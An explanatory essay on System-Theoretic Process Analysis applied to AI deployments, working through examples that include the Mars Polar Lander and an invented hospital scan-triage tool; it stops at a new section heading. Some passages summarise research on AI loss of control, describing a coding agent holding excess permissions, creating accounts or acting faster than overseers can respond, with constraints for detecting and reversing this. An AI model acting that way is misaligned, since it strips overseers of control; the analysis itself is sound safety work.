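# Hazard analysis of AI deployments with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)

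## What STPA is and why accidents happen when every part works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of safety engineering that tries to identify how a system could cause harm before it does. The analyst starts with the outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable, maps who controls what in the system, and searches that map for commands, delays and gaps in information that could cause those outcomes. The standard manual is a handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also developed the theory behind the method.

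Many of the handbook's examples come from aviation, and its acknowledgements list readers at Boeing, Embraer, General Motors and the US Air Force. People working on AI safety adopted the method later. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that an AI system can give commands to something else and can also take commands from people. They add that such arrangements can create risk "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended". A bathtub example will introduce the terms needed to explain how this can happen.

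### The vocabulary of control

When a parent runs a bath for a small child, the *loss* to avoid is the child being scalded. Leveson and Thomas use the word for damage to anything stakeholders value, so a leak of private data or a failed mission can count as well as an injury.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. In this example, the hazard is bathwater hot enough to scald. The water hurts nobody if the bathroom is empty and locked, but in the worst case the child climbs in while the parent looks for a towel. Engineers separate the hazard from outside conditions because they can usually do something about the hazard, while the conditions, such as what the child does, may be beyond their control. A *safety constraint* prohibits the hazard by requiring, in this case, that the bathwater stay below scalding temperature.

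The parent is the *controller*. Opening the hot tap, adding cold water and shutting both taps are *control actions*. The parent gets *feedback* by dipping a hand in the water, and the *process model* is what the parent then believes about the temperature. Engineers often call a person's process model a mental model, and a program's process model is a set of stored values.

Suppose the parent dips a hand in at the end far from the taps. The water there is lukewarm, so the parent turns up the hot tap, and the water at the other end goes past the limit. The taps and boiler work, and the hand correctly senses the temperature at the spot it touched. The parent's decision was sensible given what they believed, but they were wrong about the bath as a whole. Turning up the hot tap was therefore an *unsafe control action*, one that leads to a hazard when a controller gives it, or withholds it, in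 a particular context. In a cold bath, the same action would have been right. A *loss scenario* is an explanation of how the unsafe control action came about. Loss scenarios also cover cases where the controller chooses correctly but the action has no effect, as when the parent opens the cold tap and the supply is off.

Loops like this one form layers. A landlord sets the boiler's maximum temperature, and an inspector checks on the landlord. A *control structure* is a drawing of all the controllers, the actions each can take, and the feedback each receives.

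Leveson and Thomas illustrate how much feedback matters with an example from Ioana Koglbauer at the University of Graz. The pedals in her university's flight simulator kept breaking, although they were the same production pedals used in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator software did not show the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Someone looking only at the pedals would have bought stronger ones or sent the pilots for training.

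### STAMP: accidents as failures of control

STPA is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an account of why accidents happen that Leveson set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). STAMP is a set of assumptions about what causes accidents and doesn't include a procedure for analysis. STPA is one of the tools built on those assumptions.

The older assumption, according to Leveson, is that an engineer can understand a system by studying each part separately and adding up the results. This works for some properties, such as a machine's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its parts. Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which it works in general. The parts must operate independently and act the same alone as they do in place. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect influences, and it must be possible to examine interactions two at a time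 and then combine them.

Leveson argues that safety often fails to meet these conditions. It is an *emergent* property, one that arises from how the parts interact and that no part has by itself. For example, each airline could draw up a sensible schedule, and all their flights could still arrive at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. The distance between aircraft depends on the traffic as a whole, so somebody has to control the traffic as a whole. STAMP treats every accident as a case where the controls in place did not enforce a necessary constraint on the system's behaviour. A snapped bolt still counts as a cause, alongside wrong beliefs, missing feedback, conflicting orders and bad requirements.

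Leveson and Thomas grant that the older assumptions hold, at least roughly, for the electromechanical equipment of earlier decades. They think the assumptions hold less well for systems that use software, because software lets designers connect many more parts in ways that nobody can fully foresee.

In their mildest and perhaps clearest example, the car ferries of Washington State stopped running one day because rental cars could not be driven off in port. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, and the ferry's motion triggered the device in parked cars. Both the device and the ferry worked as intended. This is an *interaction failure*, a loss that occurs even though every component meets its own specification.

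### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

The usual example of an accident in which every part worked is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth as planned, and made no further contact. It sent no data during the descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as an early shutdown of the descent engines. The board could not exclude other causes but had little doubt about this one.

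The lander had to cut its engines as soon as it stood on the ground. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the flight software read every sensor once every 10 milliseconds. Two touchdown readings in a row from one leg counted as a landing, so that a single stray reading could do no harm. The flight-software chapter of the board's findings, in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, reconstructs the rest:

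1. About four minutes after the lander entered the atmosphere, its legs unfolded. In ground tests the jolt of unfolding usually produced a false touchdown signal, which lasted roughly 5 to 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings.
2. The software stored "touchdown" for that leg. The jolt died away and the sensor went back to reading correctly, but no line of code reset the stored value.
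3. About a minute later the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, the point from which the software had permission to stop the engines. The software first checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position. It found none and marked the sensors as healthy.
4. The software now held a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act. It shut the engines down. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and hit the surface at about 20.

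After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of a sister craft twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal that lasted long enough to stop the engines.

In the terms of the bathtub example, the flight software was the controller, engine shutdown was the control action, and the leg sensors provided the feedback. The stored touchdown value was the process model, and it wrongly indicated that the spacecraft had landed.

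The legs unfolded, the radar measured the altitude, and the engines responded to commands. The sensors reacted to the jolt just as they had in a leg test in June 1997. It is harder to say whether the software failed. Engineers had specified in the requirements for the whole spacecraft that use of the sensor data must not begin until 12 metres above the surface, a figure they later raised to 40. They left this requirement out of the software's own specification, so the code did everything that specification literally asked for. The accident therefore fits the definition of an interaction failure, but only because the specification was defective. JPL's board wrote of "software errors", and it would be an overstatement to say that nothing was wrong with the software.

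Leveson and Thomas get one detail slightly wrong. They write that the software engineers decided to start reading the sensors early, to even out the load on the processor. In the requirements that the board reproduces, the early start is a system-level requirement, given for the same reason. If anything, this helps their argument, because it means the people responsible for the overall design made the decision, rather than the programmers.

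Testing also missed the flaw. Engineers had simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, the obvious way for such a part to fail, and the software correctly ignored it. Nobody simulated a healthy sensor giving a brief false signal. The programmers reviewed the code two weeks after the 1997 leg test, without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 a test of the legs with the flight software running might have exposed the flaw, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from getting through. Technicians fixed the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors now responded, but they did not unfold the legs again. The flaw came to light when someone testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and found that the engines shut down anyway.

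### Two older methods

In a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the components of a system, write down the ways each one can fail, and trace the effects of each failure up to the whole system. Leveson and Thomas, who are critics of FMEA, treat it as a clear example of analyzing a system by breaking it into parts.

In *fault tree analysis*, the analyst puts an unwanted event at the top of a diagram and works down through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR gates, until the branches end in basic events, typically component failures. H. A. Watson devised the technique at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

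Analysts can attach probabilities to a fault tree. If an accident requires both A and B, and the two are independent, its probability is P(A) × P(B), so two failures with a one-in-a-thousand chance each give an accident probability of one in a million. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 aircraft battery incident in which the failures were not independent. The aircraft had a system to vent smoke through ducts if a battery malfunctioned, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so its valves could not move. Fault tree analysts call this problem common cause and can draw the shared event into every branch it affects, but only if they think of it first.

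People who cite the Mars Polar Lander accident against older methods rarely mention that JPL had a fault tree for the lander. After its sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost in September 1999, JPL gathered more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could ruin the landing. According to JPL's report, their fault tree included a premature trigger of the touchdown sensor. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, the contractor, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were left with no concerns. The fault tree therefore included the right event before the landing, but the experts did not see how working equipment could produce it. In STPA's last step, analysts look for such a path, but nobody can know whether a team using STPA in 1999 would have found it.

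### Reverse stress testing

Banks have their own way of reasoning back from disaster. In an ordinary stress test, a firm changes individual parameters and works out the effect on its finances, according to *SS31/15* (2015) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor. For example, a firm might test a jump in interest rates and find that it would have little effect.

A *reverse* stress test starts by assuming failure. *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), a chapter of the PRA's rulebook, requires a firm to "test its business plan to failure". The firm must identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the firm is willing to bear, it must take measures to prevent or reduce that risk. The PRA's accompanying guidance, also titled *Reverse stress testing* (2015), describes the exercise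 as a way to make a firm more aware of the weak points in its business model.

The idea carries over fairly easily to other fields. An analyst can choose a possible failure in any system and then search for the scenarios that would cause it.

### What "component-based" means

STPA, reverse stress testing and fault tree analysis all start from the bad outcome. Of the methods described here, only FMEA starts from the parts. Since STPA and reverse stress testing reason in the same direction, any advantage STPA has must come from something else, probably the description of the system that the analyst searches while working backward.

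The term "component-based" has no settled definition. Barrett and colleagues write of moving beyond "component-based accident models" without explaining the term. The closest explanation is Leveson and Thomas's account of decomposition. Here, an analysis is component-based if it describes a system as separate parts, each with its own ways of failing.

The PRA's rule does not require a bank to divide itself into parts, so a reverse stress test need not be component-based. A bank could instead search a map of its internal controls, if it had one. The useful comparison is between STPA and a reverse stress test that works through a list of components.

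In the bathroom example, an analyst working from a list of component failures would start from the scalded child and ask how the boiler, the thermostat and the taps could each break. This would quickly turn up a faulty thermostat. It would turn up the parent testing the water at the wrong end of the tub only if the analyst had listed the parent as a component, with "misjudges the temperature" as a way of failing. A careful analyst might well do that, but the entry would not show why the parent misjudged it or what to change. An analyst with a control structure has to ask what feedback the parent gets, because the diagram has an arrow for it. This example illustrates the argument for STPA, but it takes evidence to show whether the argument holds up in practice. Leveson and Thomas state that STPA found more than the older methods in every comparison, but they are advocates of the method.

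### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps and expect analysts to revise earlier steps as later ones produce new information.

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis:** the stakeholders name the losses they refuse to accept, and the analyst sets the boundary of the system and derives the hazards and safety constraints.
2. **Model the control structure:** the analyst draws the controllers, what each one controls, the control actions they can take and the feedback they receive.
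3. **Identify unsafe control actions:** for each control action, the analyst asks in which contexts giving it or withholding it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios:** the analyst works out why a controller might take an unsafe action, and how a correct action might fail to take effect.

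## Choosing the losses, the system boundary and the hazards

In the first step of STPA, analysts write three short lists (losses, hazards and safety constraints) and decide where the system ends. These choices determine much of the result, because in later steps the analysts search only for causes of what is on the lists.

The following example uses an invented hospital and is not based on any real product or incident. The hospital's imaging department uses an AI tool that examines each new scan and flags the ones that look urgent, such as a head scan with signs of bleeding. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, read flagged scans first. Imaging managers set the flagging threshold, the score above which the tool flags a scan. A vendor maintains the tool's model.

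### Whose losses count

Leveson and Thomas suggest finding losses by naming the stakeholders, asking what each values, and turning each value into a loss. Patients value their health, so one loss is death or injury. Managers value a department that other doctors trust, and the vendor values its revenue. A loss should not mention a component or a cause. "A patient dies because the tool missed a bleed" mentions both, and an analyst who writes it has already decided that the tool is at fault.

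Analysts also have to decide which stakeholders to ask. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent working inside a generic AI company and defines the losses from the company's perspective. The six losses, which do not include death or injury, are the loss of intellectual property, integrity regarding the company's own ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over internal infrastructure or code.

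They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, but explain that society is a separate stakeholder at a higher level. If someone steals a model, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. They argue that mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

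This is only partly convincing. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant near a city, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, which engineers can control, but deaths in the city still count as a loss. An AI company could likewise list harm to the public as a loss and look for hazards only on its own premises. If it lists only its own losses, harm to outsiders counts only when it also harms the company or breaches its policies. Carlucci and colleagues are more convincing about losses as remote as humanity losing control of the planet, because so much of what could lead to such a loss is beyond one company's influence.

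Mixed lists cause a different problem when stakeholders' interests conflict. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for machine learning and worked through an example on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Their list of losses includes the reputation of the vendor, Northpointe, alongside justice, privacy and the judge's credibility. Suppose an outside audit finds the predictions biased. Publishing the audit would hurt Northpointe's reputation and probably help justice, so an analyst who gave both losses equal weight could write a constraint against publishing it. It helps to record who would suffer each loss and to rank the losses.

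### Three kinds of loss

Rismani and colleagues sorted the losses from three case studies (a sepsis alert for premature babies, automated insulin dosing and image generators for storyboards) into three kinds. *Safety-critical* losses are the traditional ones: death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. *Performance-related* losses occur when a system works less well than people expect, or when a person or organisation loses money or reputation. *Sociotechnical* losses are the other harms to individuals and groups, such as loss of privacy, justice or autonomy.

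An engineer used to working on aircraft would probably overlook sociotechnical losses before any others. Rismani and colleagues recommend looking for them in regulations, research with affected communities, and existing catalogues of harm. One catalogue, by Shelby and colleagues, has five categories: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and social-system harms.

The three kinds are more useful as prompts than as a classification. Rismani and colleagues classify a physician's loss of credibility as performance-related in the sepsis case, but a judge's as an interpersonal harm in the COMPAS example.

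They expect a finished list to have four to six losses, and ten at most. The hospital's list has four:

- L-1: Death or injury of a patient (safety-critical).
- L-2: Loss of the department's credibility with the doctors who order scans (performance-related).
- L-3: Loss of equal treatment for patients with equal medical need (sociotechnical).
- L-4: Loss of patients' privacy (sociotechnical).

The list of losses leaves out the vendor's revenue because the analyst works for the hospital. Leveson and Thomas advise writing such exclusions down, which lets anyone who disagrees object to them.

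### Vague, contested and missing losses

In their supplement, Rismani and colleagues list "loss of quality" as a fifth loss for the sepsis alert. For clinicians this means quality of care, and for the development team it means quality of technology. All five hazards they list for the preparation of the training data lead to this loss. Analysts can rank hazards by the losses they lead to, but a loss that every hazard leads to doesn't help with the ranking. Splitting it into two losses would at least separate poor quality of care from poor quality of technology.

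People sometimes disagree about whether something is a loss, as in the dispute Barrett and colleagues describe over loss of control of an AI system. On one view, losing control is a psychological harm in itself. On the more common view, it puts the system into a hazardous state, which may then lead to harm. Carlucci and colleagues list loss of human control among their losses. If it is a loss, the company must prevent it even when the AI keeps doing useful work and nobody gets hurt, whereas if it is a hazard, the analyst has to name the further loss it could lead to.

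People at the hospital could have the same argument about waiting. Staff may see a long wait for a result as a state that sometimes leads to injury, while a patient who lies awake for a week may see the wait itself as a loss. Leveson and Thomas leave this choice to the stakeholders, and say that management, regulators or customers may define the list of losses.

Missing losses are harder to notice. Analysts can add hazards later, but every hazard has to lead to a listed loss, so the analysis can leave out harm to people whom nobody consulted. Experts largely lead safety analysis, as de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, and the stakeholders those experts consult tend to be insiders.

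The researchers involved a wider group in analysing Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Eight people took part, drawn from municipal staff, ombudsmen (public mediators) and civil society organisations. The municipality describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms, including the data it uses, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. The participants helped identify hazards that the researchers could not have found from the register alone, including denial of benefits, deteriorating system performance, and people's inability to contest wrongful decisions.

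The study used a public register for comparison, though, and a competent team of safety experts might have found the same hazards. It also had no group of benefit claimants; the ombudsmen and civil society organisations stood in for them. The study is decent evidence that public documentation is a poor basis for this step, and weaker evidence about how much outsiders add to an expert analysis.

Rismani and colleagues argue that listing the losses first, as STPA does, can't force an analyst to be thorough, but it makes omissions visible and open to challenge. They also suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their results. In the hospital, managers writing the list alone would be most likely to miss L-3, since the average wait can fall while one group of patients waits longer.

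### Where the system ends

Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system boundary to include the parts over which the system's designers have some control. Rismani and colleagues also take into account how much the analyst knows about each part and what any relevant regulation requires the analysis to cover.

Rismani and colleagues drew their system boundaries around the processes of developing and using the AI system, rather than around the model, because developers said they had little insight into, or control over, what a model had learned internally. The developers did control the choice of data, the labels, the learning algorithm and the performance measures.

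A boundary around the model also leaves out the people who use it. The sepsis model could pass an audit of its accuracy and fairness, and a baby could still be harmed because a clinician misread an alert or trusted it too much.

A boundary can also be too loose. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to tell whether anyone inside the boundary could control a given hazard. They narrowed it to generating and sharing one specific output, such as a storyboard. People within that boundary can limit the spread of false or harmful content by choosing their prompts, applying safety filters and deciding whether to publish.

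In the hospital, the system starts when a scan enters the reading queue and ends when the radiologist's report reaches the doctor who ordered the scan. It includes the tool, the radiologists, the imaging managers, and the vendor's maintenance of the model, which the hospital can influence through its contract. It excludes the number of patients who arrive, how ill they are, and how the vendor originally trained the model.

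Moving the boundary can turn a hazard into a cause. In the COMPAS example, Rismani and colleagues treat training data that omits some racial groups as a hazard, because one of their boundaries includes data preparation. For the hospital, a gap in the training data is one possible reason some patients wait too long, so it belongs with the other causes in the last step of the analysis.

### Wording a hazard

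In the handbook, a well-formed hazard consists of the system, the condition to prevent, and the losses that the condition can lead to. The condition must be one that the system never needs to be in. Being in flight is therefore not a hazard for an aircraft, even though it could crash, because it has to fly to do its job. Similarly, a scan waiting in a queue is not a hazard, because waiting is a normal part of the system's operation.

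A first attempt for the hospital might read "The AI tool fails to flag an urgent scan." This describes the failure of a component, which is only one possible cause of harm. An analyst who started from it would look for reasons why the tool misses scans. They could easily overlook the day when the tool correctly flags an urgent scan and the scan then waits behind a long line of other flagged scans. A better version is:

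- H-1: The imaging department leaves an urgent scan unread past the time limit for the patient's condition. [L-1, L-2]

H-1 covers both cases because it applies regardless of why the scan is late. The department can also control how long a scan waits, though not how fast a bleed grows. Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, and "an unsafe delay" would not specify how long is too long. H-1 requires doctors to set a limit for each condition.

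Published hazards don't always meet this standard. One hazard in the COMPAS example is "The judge misuses the system." It refers to one person, doesn't specify which uses are wrong, and isn't linked to a loss.

The hospital's other hazards are:

- H-2: The department issues a report that omits an urgent finding visible on the scan. [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: The department makes one group of patients wait longer than other patients whose scans are equally urgent. [L-1, L-2, L-3]
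- H-4: The department stores scans where people with no authorised reason to see them can open them. [L-2, L-4]

Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards once there are more than about seven to ten. For a large analysis, they also allow splitting a hazard by asking what somebody must control to prevent it. For H-1, the things to control would include the flagging, the reading order and the number of radiologists on duty.

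### From hazards to constraints

The analyst inverts the hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the department must read every urgent scan within the time limit." Leveson and Thomas add a second level of constraints for when prevention fails. These take the form "if the hazard occurs, then" somebody must act to prevent or reduce the loss. Carlucci and colleagues add a third level, which they call informal, for recovery after a loss.

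One of their hazards is an AI system with more permissions than its task requires. At the first level, the company must restrict permissions to the minimum. If the system has excess permissions anyway, the company must detect and revoke them before the system uses them. If the system has already used them and caused a loss, the company must also undo the system's changes, including removing any accounts it created.

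The hospital's constraints follow the same pattern.

| Hazard | Prevent the state | Detect the state and leave it | Recover after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: late reading | The department must read every urgent scan within the time limit. | If an urgent scan passes the limit, the department must notice and have a radiologist read it at once. | The department must alert the patient's doctors and find any other overdue scans. |
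| H-2: missed finding | Reports must include every urgent finding visible on the scan. | If a report omits one, the department must notice and correct it before doctors rely on it. | The department must alert the patient's doctors and recheck similar reports. |
| H-3: unequal waits | Patients with equally urgent scans must wait equally long, whatever group they belong to. | If one group starts to wait longer, the department must notice and remove the difference. | The department must identify the patients who lost out and review their care. |
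| H-4: exposed scans | Only people with an authorised reason may have access to scans. | If anyone else gains access, the department must notice and end it. | The department must tell the patients and limit any further spread. |

None of these constraints prescribes a technical solution. To notice an overdue scan, the hospital could use an alarm, a clerk or a regular check of the queue. Leveson and Thomas advise against choosing a solution this early, because people may then overlook better options. Carlucci and colleagues don't always follow this advice. One of their hazards is an AI system that acts faster than its overseers can respond, and their second-level constraint requires the company to slow the system down or hold back its outputs. Both are sensible, but a reader might not think of a third option, such as letting the system do less without approval.

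The second-level constraint for H-1 also affects where the doctors set the time limit. If the limit is the last moment treatment can help, the department will discover an overdue scan only when it is too late to act. The limit has to be early enough for a radiologist to read the scan and for the doctors to treat the patient.

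## Drawing who controls what in an AI deployment

The hospital's constraints require the department to read urgent scans in time, but they don't specify which person or program has to do what. Analysts determine this in the second step of STPA by drawing a control structure.

### From responsibilities to feedback

Leveson and Thomas recommend diagrams that place each controller directly above whatever it has authority over. Downward arrows show control actions, upward arrows show feedback, and sideways arrows show any other information. The type of arrow doesn't depend on how the information travels, so a shouted instruction gets the same type as one sent over a network.

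Analysts can fill in the diagram in a fixed order. They first turn the safety constraints into responsibilities and assign each one to a controller. They then ask what actions the controller needs, what information it needs to choose between them, and what feedback would provide that information. In Leveson and Thomas's example, braking must not make an aircraft lose directional control, so the brake computer is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid. The computer therefore needs to detect skids, which it can do from the wheel speeds.

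Feedback comes last because an analyst who starts with a manager's responsibilities may find that a necessary report doesn't exist. Starting with the reports the manager already receives will probably produce a control loop that looks complete, even if it leaves out a report the manager needs.

It can be hard to tell who controls whom. Pilots who declare an emergency make air traffic control respond, but they have no authority over it, so Leveson and Thomas treat the declaration as feedback. Air traffic control does have authority over pilots, even though a pilot may disobey an instruction if safety requires it. A downward arrow means only that somebody can give an instruction, not that anybody follows it.

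### When staff have to follow the tool

Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams of the sepsis alert for premature babies. In the first, physicians may ignore the alarm, so they are at the top and the alarm reaches them as feedback. In the second, physicians have to use the alert system, so it is above them and the alarm is a control action. The model is the same in both diagrams. At the time, the model was running in the background for research and no clinician was using it, so either arrangement was still possible.

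An official rule doesn't always settle where a tool belongs in the control diagram. According to the municipal register that de Troya and colleagues studied, caseworkers make the final decision on welfare benefits and the Avola tool only supports them. But a caseworker who departs from Avola's recommendation has to justify it in a report, which quality assurance staff check, so agreeing with a wrong recommendation is presumably less work. A civil society participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide.

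On a strict reading of the handbook, Avola still isn't a controller, because control depends on authority and the municipality holds the authority over caseworkers. A more practical test is what happens to someone who disagrees with the tool. If disagreeing means an extra report and a review, it is safer to draw the recommendation as a control action and to include the quality assurance staff in the diagram.

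Leveson and Thomas say that an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will usually find the same problems anyway in the last step of the analysis, which examines feedback. Getting it right mainly helps the analyst ask about those problems sooner. Rismani and colleagues drew the alarm as a control action and went straight on to ask what would happen if it were missing, false, late or too frequent.

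Barrett and colleagues describe other arrangements, such as a person who runs a process through an automated controller that contains AI, or a person who makes decisions with an AI's help. A single tool can combine several of these arrangements, so it often makes sense to decide where it belongs in the diagram separately for each action.

### What an analyst can know about a learned model

Besides its process model, every controller has a *control algorithm*, which Barrett and colleagues define as the way it uses its process model, feedback and other inputs to select actions. A thermostat's control algorithm is a single rule. Investigators of the Mars Polar Lander could trace the stored touchdown value through the software. Analysts can't yet do such tracing reliably with a learned model, whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training.

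Analysts can still fill in much of the diagram's box for a learned model. According to the guide by Rismani and colleagues, a controller needs a goal, a set of actions, information about what it controls, and an understanding of how that thing behaves. A learned model's actions and the information it receives are usually easy to find out. Its goal is only partly known, because it may have learned something other than what its developers intended, and its understanding of what it controls is hidden.

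The hospital's tool can flag a scan or leave it unflagged. It receives only the images, so whatever the model has learned, it can't take into account how many flagged scans are waiting.

For the hidden parts, the analyst has to rely on test results, record them as assumptions, and note which version of the model they apply to. Civil society participants in the Avola study raised the same problem, saying it was unclear whether the risk assessments were still relevant to the version in use. A tool can also be opaque to outsiders just because its owner publishes too little. Avola isn't a learned model, and legal experts validate its rules, but the participants found that the register revealed very little about how it worked in practice.

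### Datasets, filters, vendors and regulators

A dataset belongs low in the diagram because people act on it and it doesn't act on anything itself. Rismani and colleagues drew the sepsis dataset as a controlled process, under the teams that collected and processed the data. In their diagram for image generators, a specialist in responsible AI gives safety requirements to product managers, who pass them on to data scientists. The data scientists send no feedback to the specialist, who therefore can't tell whether the dataset meets the requirements. Rismani and colleagues suggest that somebody may need to approve the quality of the data.

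Image generators also have safety filters, programs that block disallowed prompts and images. Rismani and colleagues drew these as controlled processes too. But a filter also controls which images reach the user, so it fits better below the developers who set its threshold and above the model's output. Leveson and Thomas put aircraft automation in a similar place, between the crew and the physical aircraft.

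*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products that use machine learning, counts training, human oversight and government regulations as controllers. Naming the body responsible for each is better, because a regulator, unlike a regulation, can receive feedback, and the diagram should show whether it does.

In the Avola study, municipal staff supplied much of the upper part of the diagram. Aldermen commission the tool, approve or reject it before use, and report to the city council. A ministry and both houses of parliament are above the council. The contractor that developed Avola was harder to place in the diagram, and civil society participants asked which body it was accountable to.

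### Influence without authority

People also affect each other in ways that are neither commands nor feedback. Rismani and colleagues concede that STPA captures collaborative decisions and social influence poorly. In the Avola study, for example, civil society organisations have no authority over the municipality, but they can publish research, run campaigns and persuade policymakers who do.

The ombudsman staff had a more basic objection. One of them said their work concerned "the human interest" and called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking". Another said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The ombudsman staff contributed less to the maps than the other two groups.

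Sideways arrows are a partial answer. Rismani and colleagues used them for physicians who worked with the developers of the sepsis model. But a sideways arrow records only that information passes, and analysts scrutinize it less than a downward arrow, because the third step examines control actions, which are drawn as downward arrows. Suppose a respected radiologist tells her colleagues that most of the tool's flags are noise. They may start to take flags less seriously, even though she has no authority over them. An analyst who already knows about this can record it as a change in the colleagues' process models, but nothing in the diagram would prompt other analysts to look for it.

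Analysts can handle joint decisions by putting the whole group in one box, as Leveson and Thomas do with a flight crew, but then the diagram doesn't show disagreements within the group. Interviews are probably a better way to find such influences than adding more arrows to the diagram.

### How much detail to draw

Leveson and Thomas advise starting with an abstract diagram and adding detail later. One controller, one control action and one controlled process are enough to begin the next step. Rismani and colleagues suggest a first draft with three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five control actions.

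Carlucci and colleagues limited their diagram of an AI company to three controllers: a safety and security oversight function, a software engineer and the coding agent, with the company's codebase at the bottom. They judged that showing mechanisms such as monitoring, code review and access control separately would make the diagram too dense for an exploratory study. They also warned that different analysts would plausibly draw different structures from the same sources.

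A coarse diagram can hide the problem the analyst is looking for. At the coarsest level, the hospital's imaging department controls the reading of scans and receives performance reports. This loop looks complete, but to check it the analyst has to separate the managers from the radiologists and ask which figures the reports contain. Leveson and Thomas warn against labels like "feedback" and "status" for this reason, and "performance reports" is about as vague.

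A box is worth splitting when the people in it see different information or could give conflicting instructions. A label needs splitting when one of the numbers it covers could improve while another gets worse.

### The hospital's control structure

The first draft for the hospital has four controllers. The imaging managers are at the top, with authority over the radiologists and, through the contract, over the vendor's maintenance work. The managers and the vendor both act on the tool. The tool sits above the radiologists for reading order, because the managers require them to read flagged scans first, but it has no authority over what they write in their reports. The scans and reports are at the bottom.

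| Controller | Responsibilities | Control actions | What the controller needs to know | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging managers | Choose how readily the tool flags scans; make sure radiologists can read urgent scans in time | Set the flagging threshold; start or stop flagging for a type of scan; set the reading order; assign radiologists to shifts | What share of urgent scans the tool flags; how many flagged scans are waiting and for how long | Monthly figures for the tool's sensitivity, the share of urgent scans that it flags |
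| Vendor | Keep the model accurate as scanners and patients change | Update the model | Whether the model still recognises urgent scans | The tool's flags and the radiologists' findings, for comparison |
| AI tool | Pick out urgent scans | Flag a scan | Whether the scan shows an urgent finding | The scan's images |
| Radiologists | Read scans in the required order; report every urgent finding | Read a scan; issue a report | Which scans are waiting; what each scan shows | The list of waiting scans, with flags; the images |

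### Checking the diagram

Several checks are quick to make:

- Somebody is responsible for every constraint. The draft fails this check, because none of the four controllers decides who may open stored scans (H-4). A second draft needs an archive administrator, who grants and withdraws access and sees a log of who opened what.
- Every control action has a named controller. Policies often hide a gap here with phrases like "the threshold will be reviewed", which leave out who reviews it. In the hospital's table each action belongs to someone.
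- Anyone who can widen the use of the tool has a counterpart who can narrow it. The hospital's managers can both start and stop flagging for a type of scan. Carlucci and colleagues found gaps of this kind, and actions without a named controller, in what AI developers publish about their governance.
- Two controllers that act on the same thing can find out what the other has done. If the vendor's update raises the model's scores, the managers' old threshold will produce more flags. The hospital needs a sideways arrow for the vendor to announce updates.

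The remaining check is that every controller has feedback about what it acts on. This takes more thought, because a controller may receive plenty of information and still lack the part it needs. In Rismani and colleagues' diagram of automated insulin dosing, a glucose monitor sends readings to the learning program that sets the dose, but the patient has no direct way to send feedback to the program or the pump. A patient who feels ill while the monitor shows a normal reading could do nothing within that loop.

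The Avola study contains a similar gap higher in the control structure. The aldermen rely on risk assessments when they decide whether to approve the tool, but the assessment of its effects on fundamental rights contains no error rate. The answer to the form's question about error measures is that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. De Troya and colleagues allow that the contractor may evaluate the tool rigorously without the form reflecting it, but that would help the aldermen only if somebody passed the results on.

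The hospital's managers also fail the check. The only figure they receive is the tool's sensitivity. Lowering the threshold adds flags and removes none, so the sensitivity on a given set of scans can't fall. The managers therefore can't tell from this figure that the threshold is too low.

The warning would have to come from the queue of flagged scans, which grows as the tool flags more of them. The managers receive no data on how many scans are in the queue, how long scans wait, or whether one group of patients waits longer than another (H-3). The radiologists see the queue on their screens all day, but no arrow in the diagram carries that information to the managers.

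## Finding the unsafe control actions

The managers' lack of information about the queue matters only if something they do becomes dangerous when the queue is long. In the third step of STPA, analysts look for such cases by examining each control action in the diagram in turn.

### Four ways an action can be unsafe

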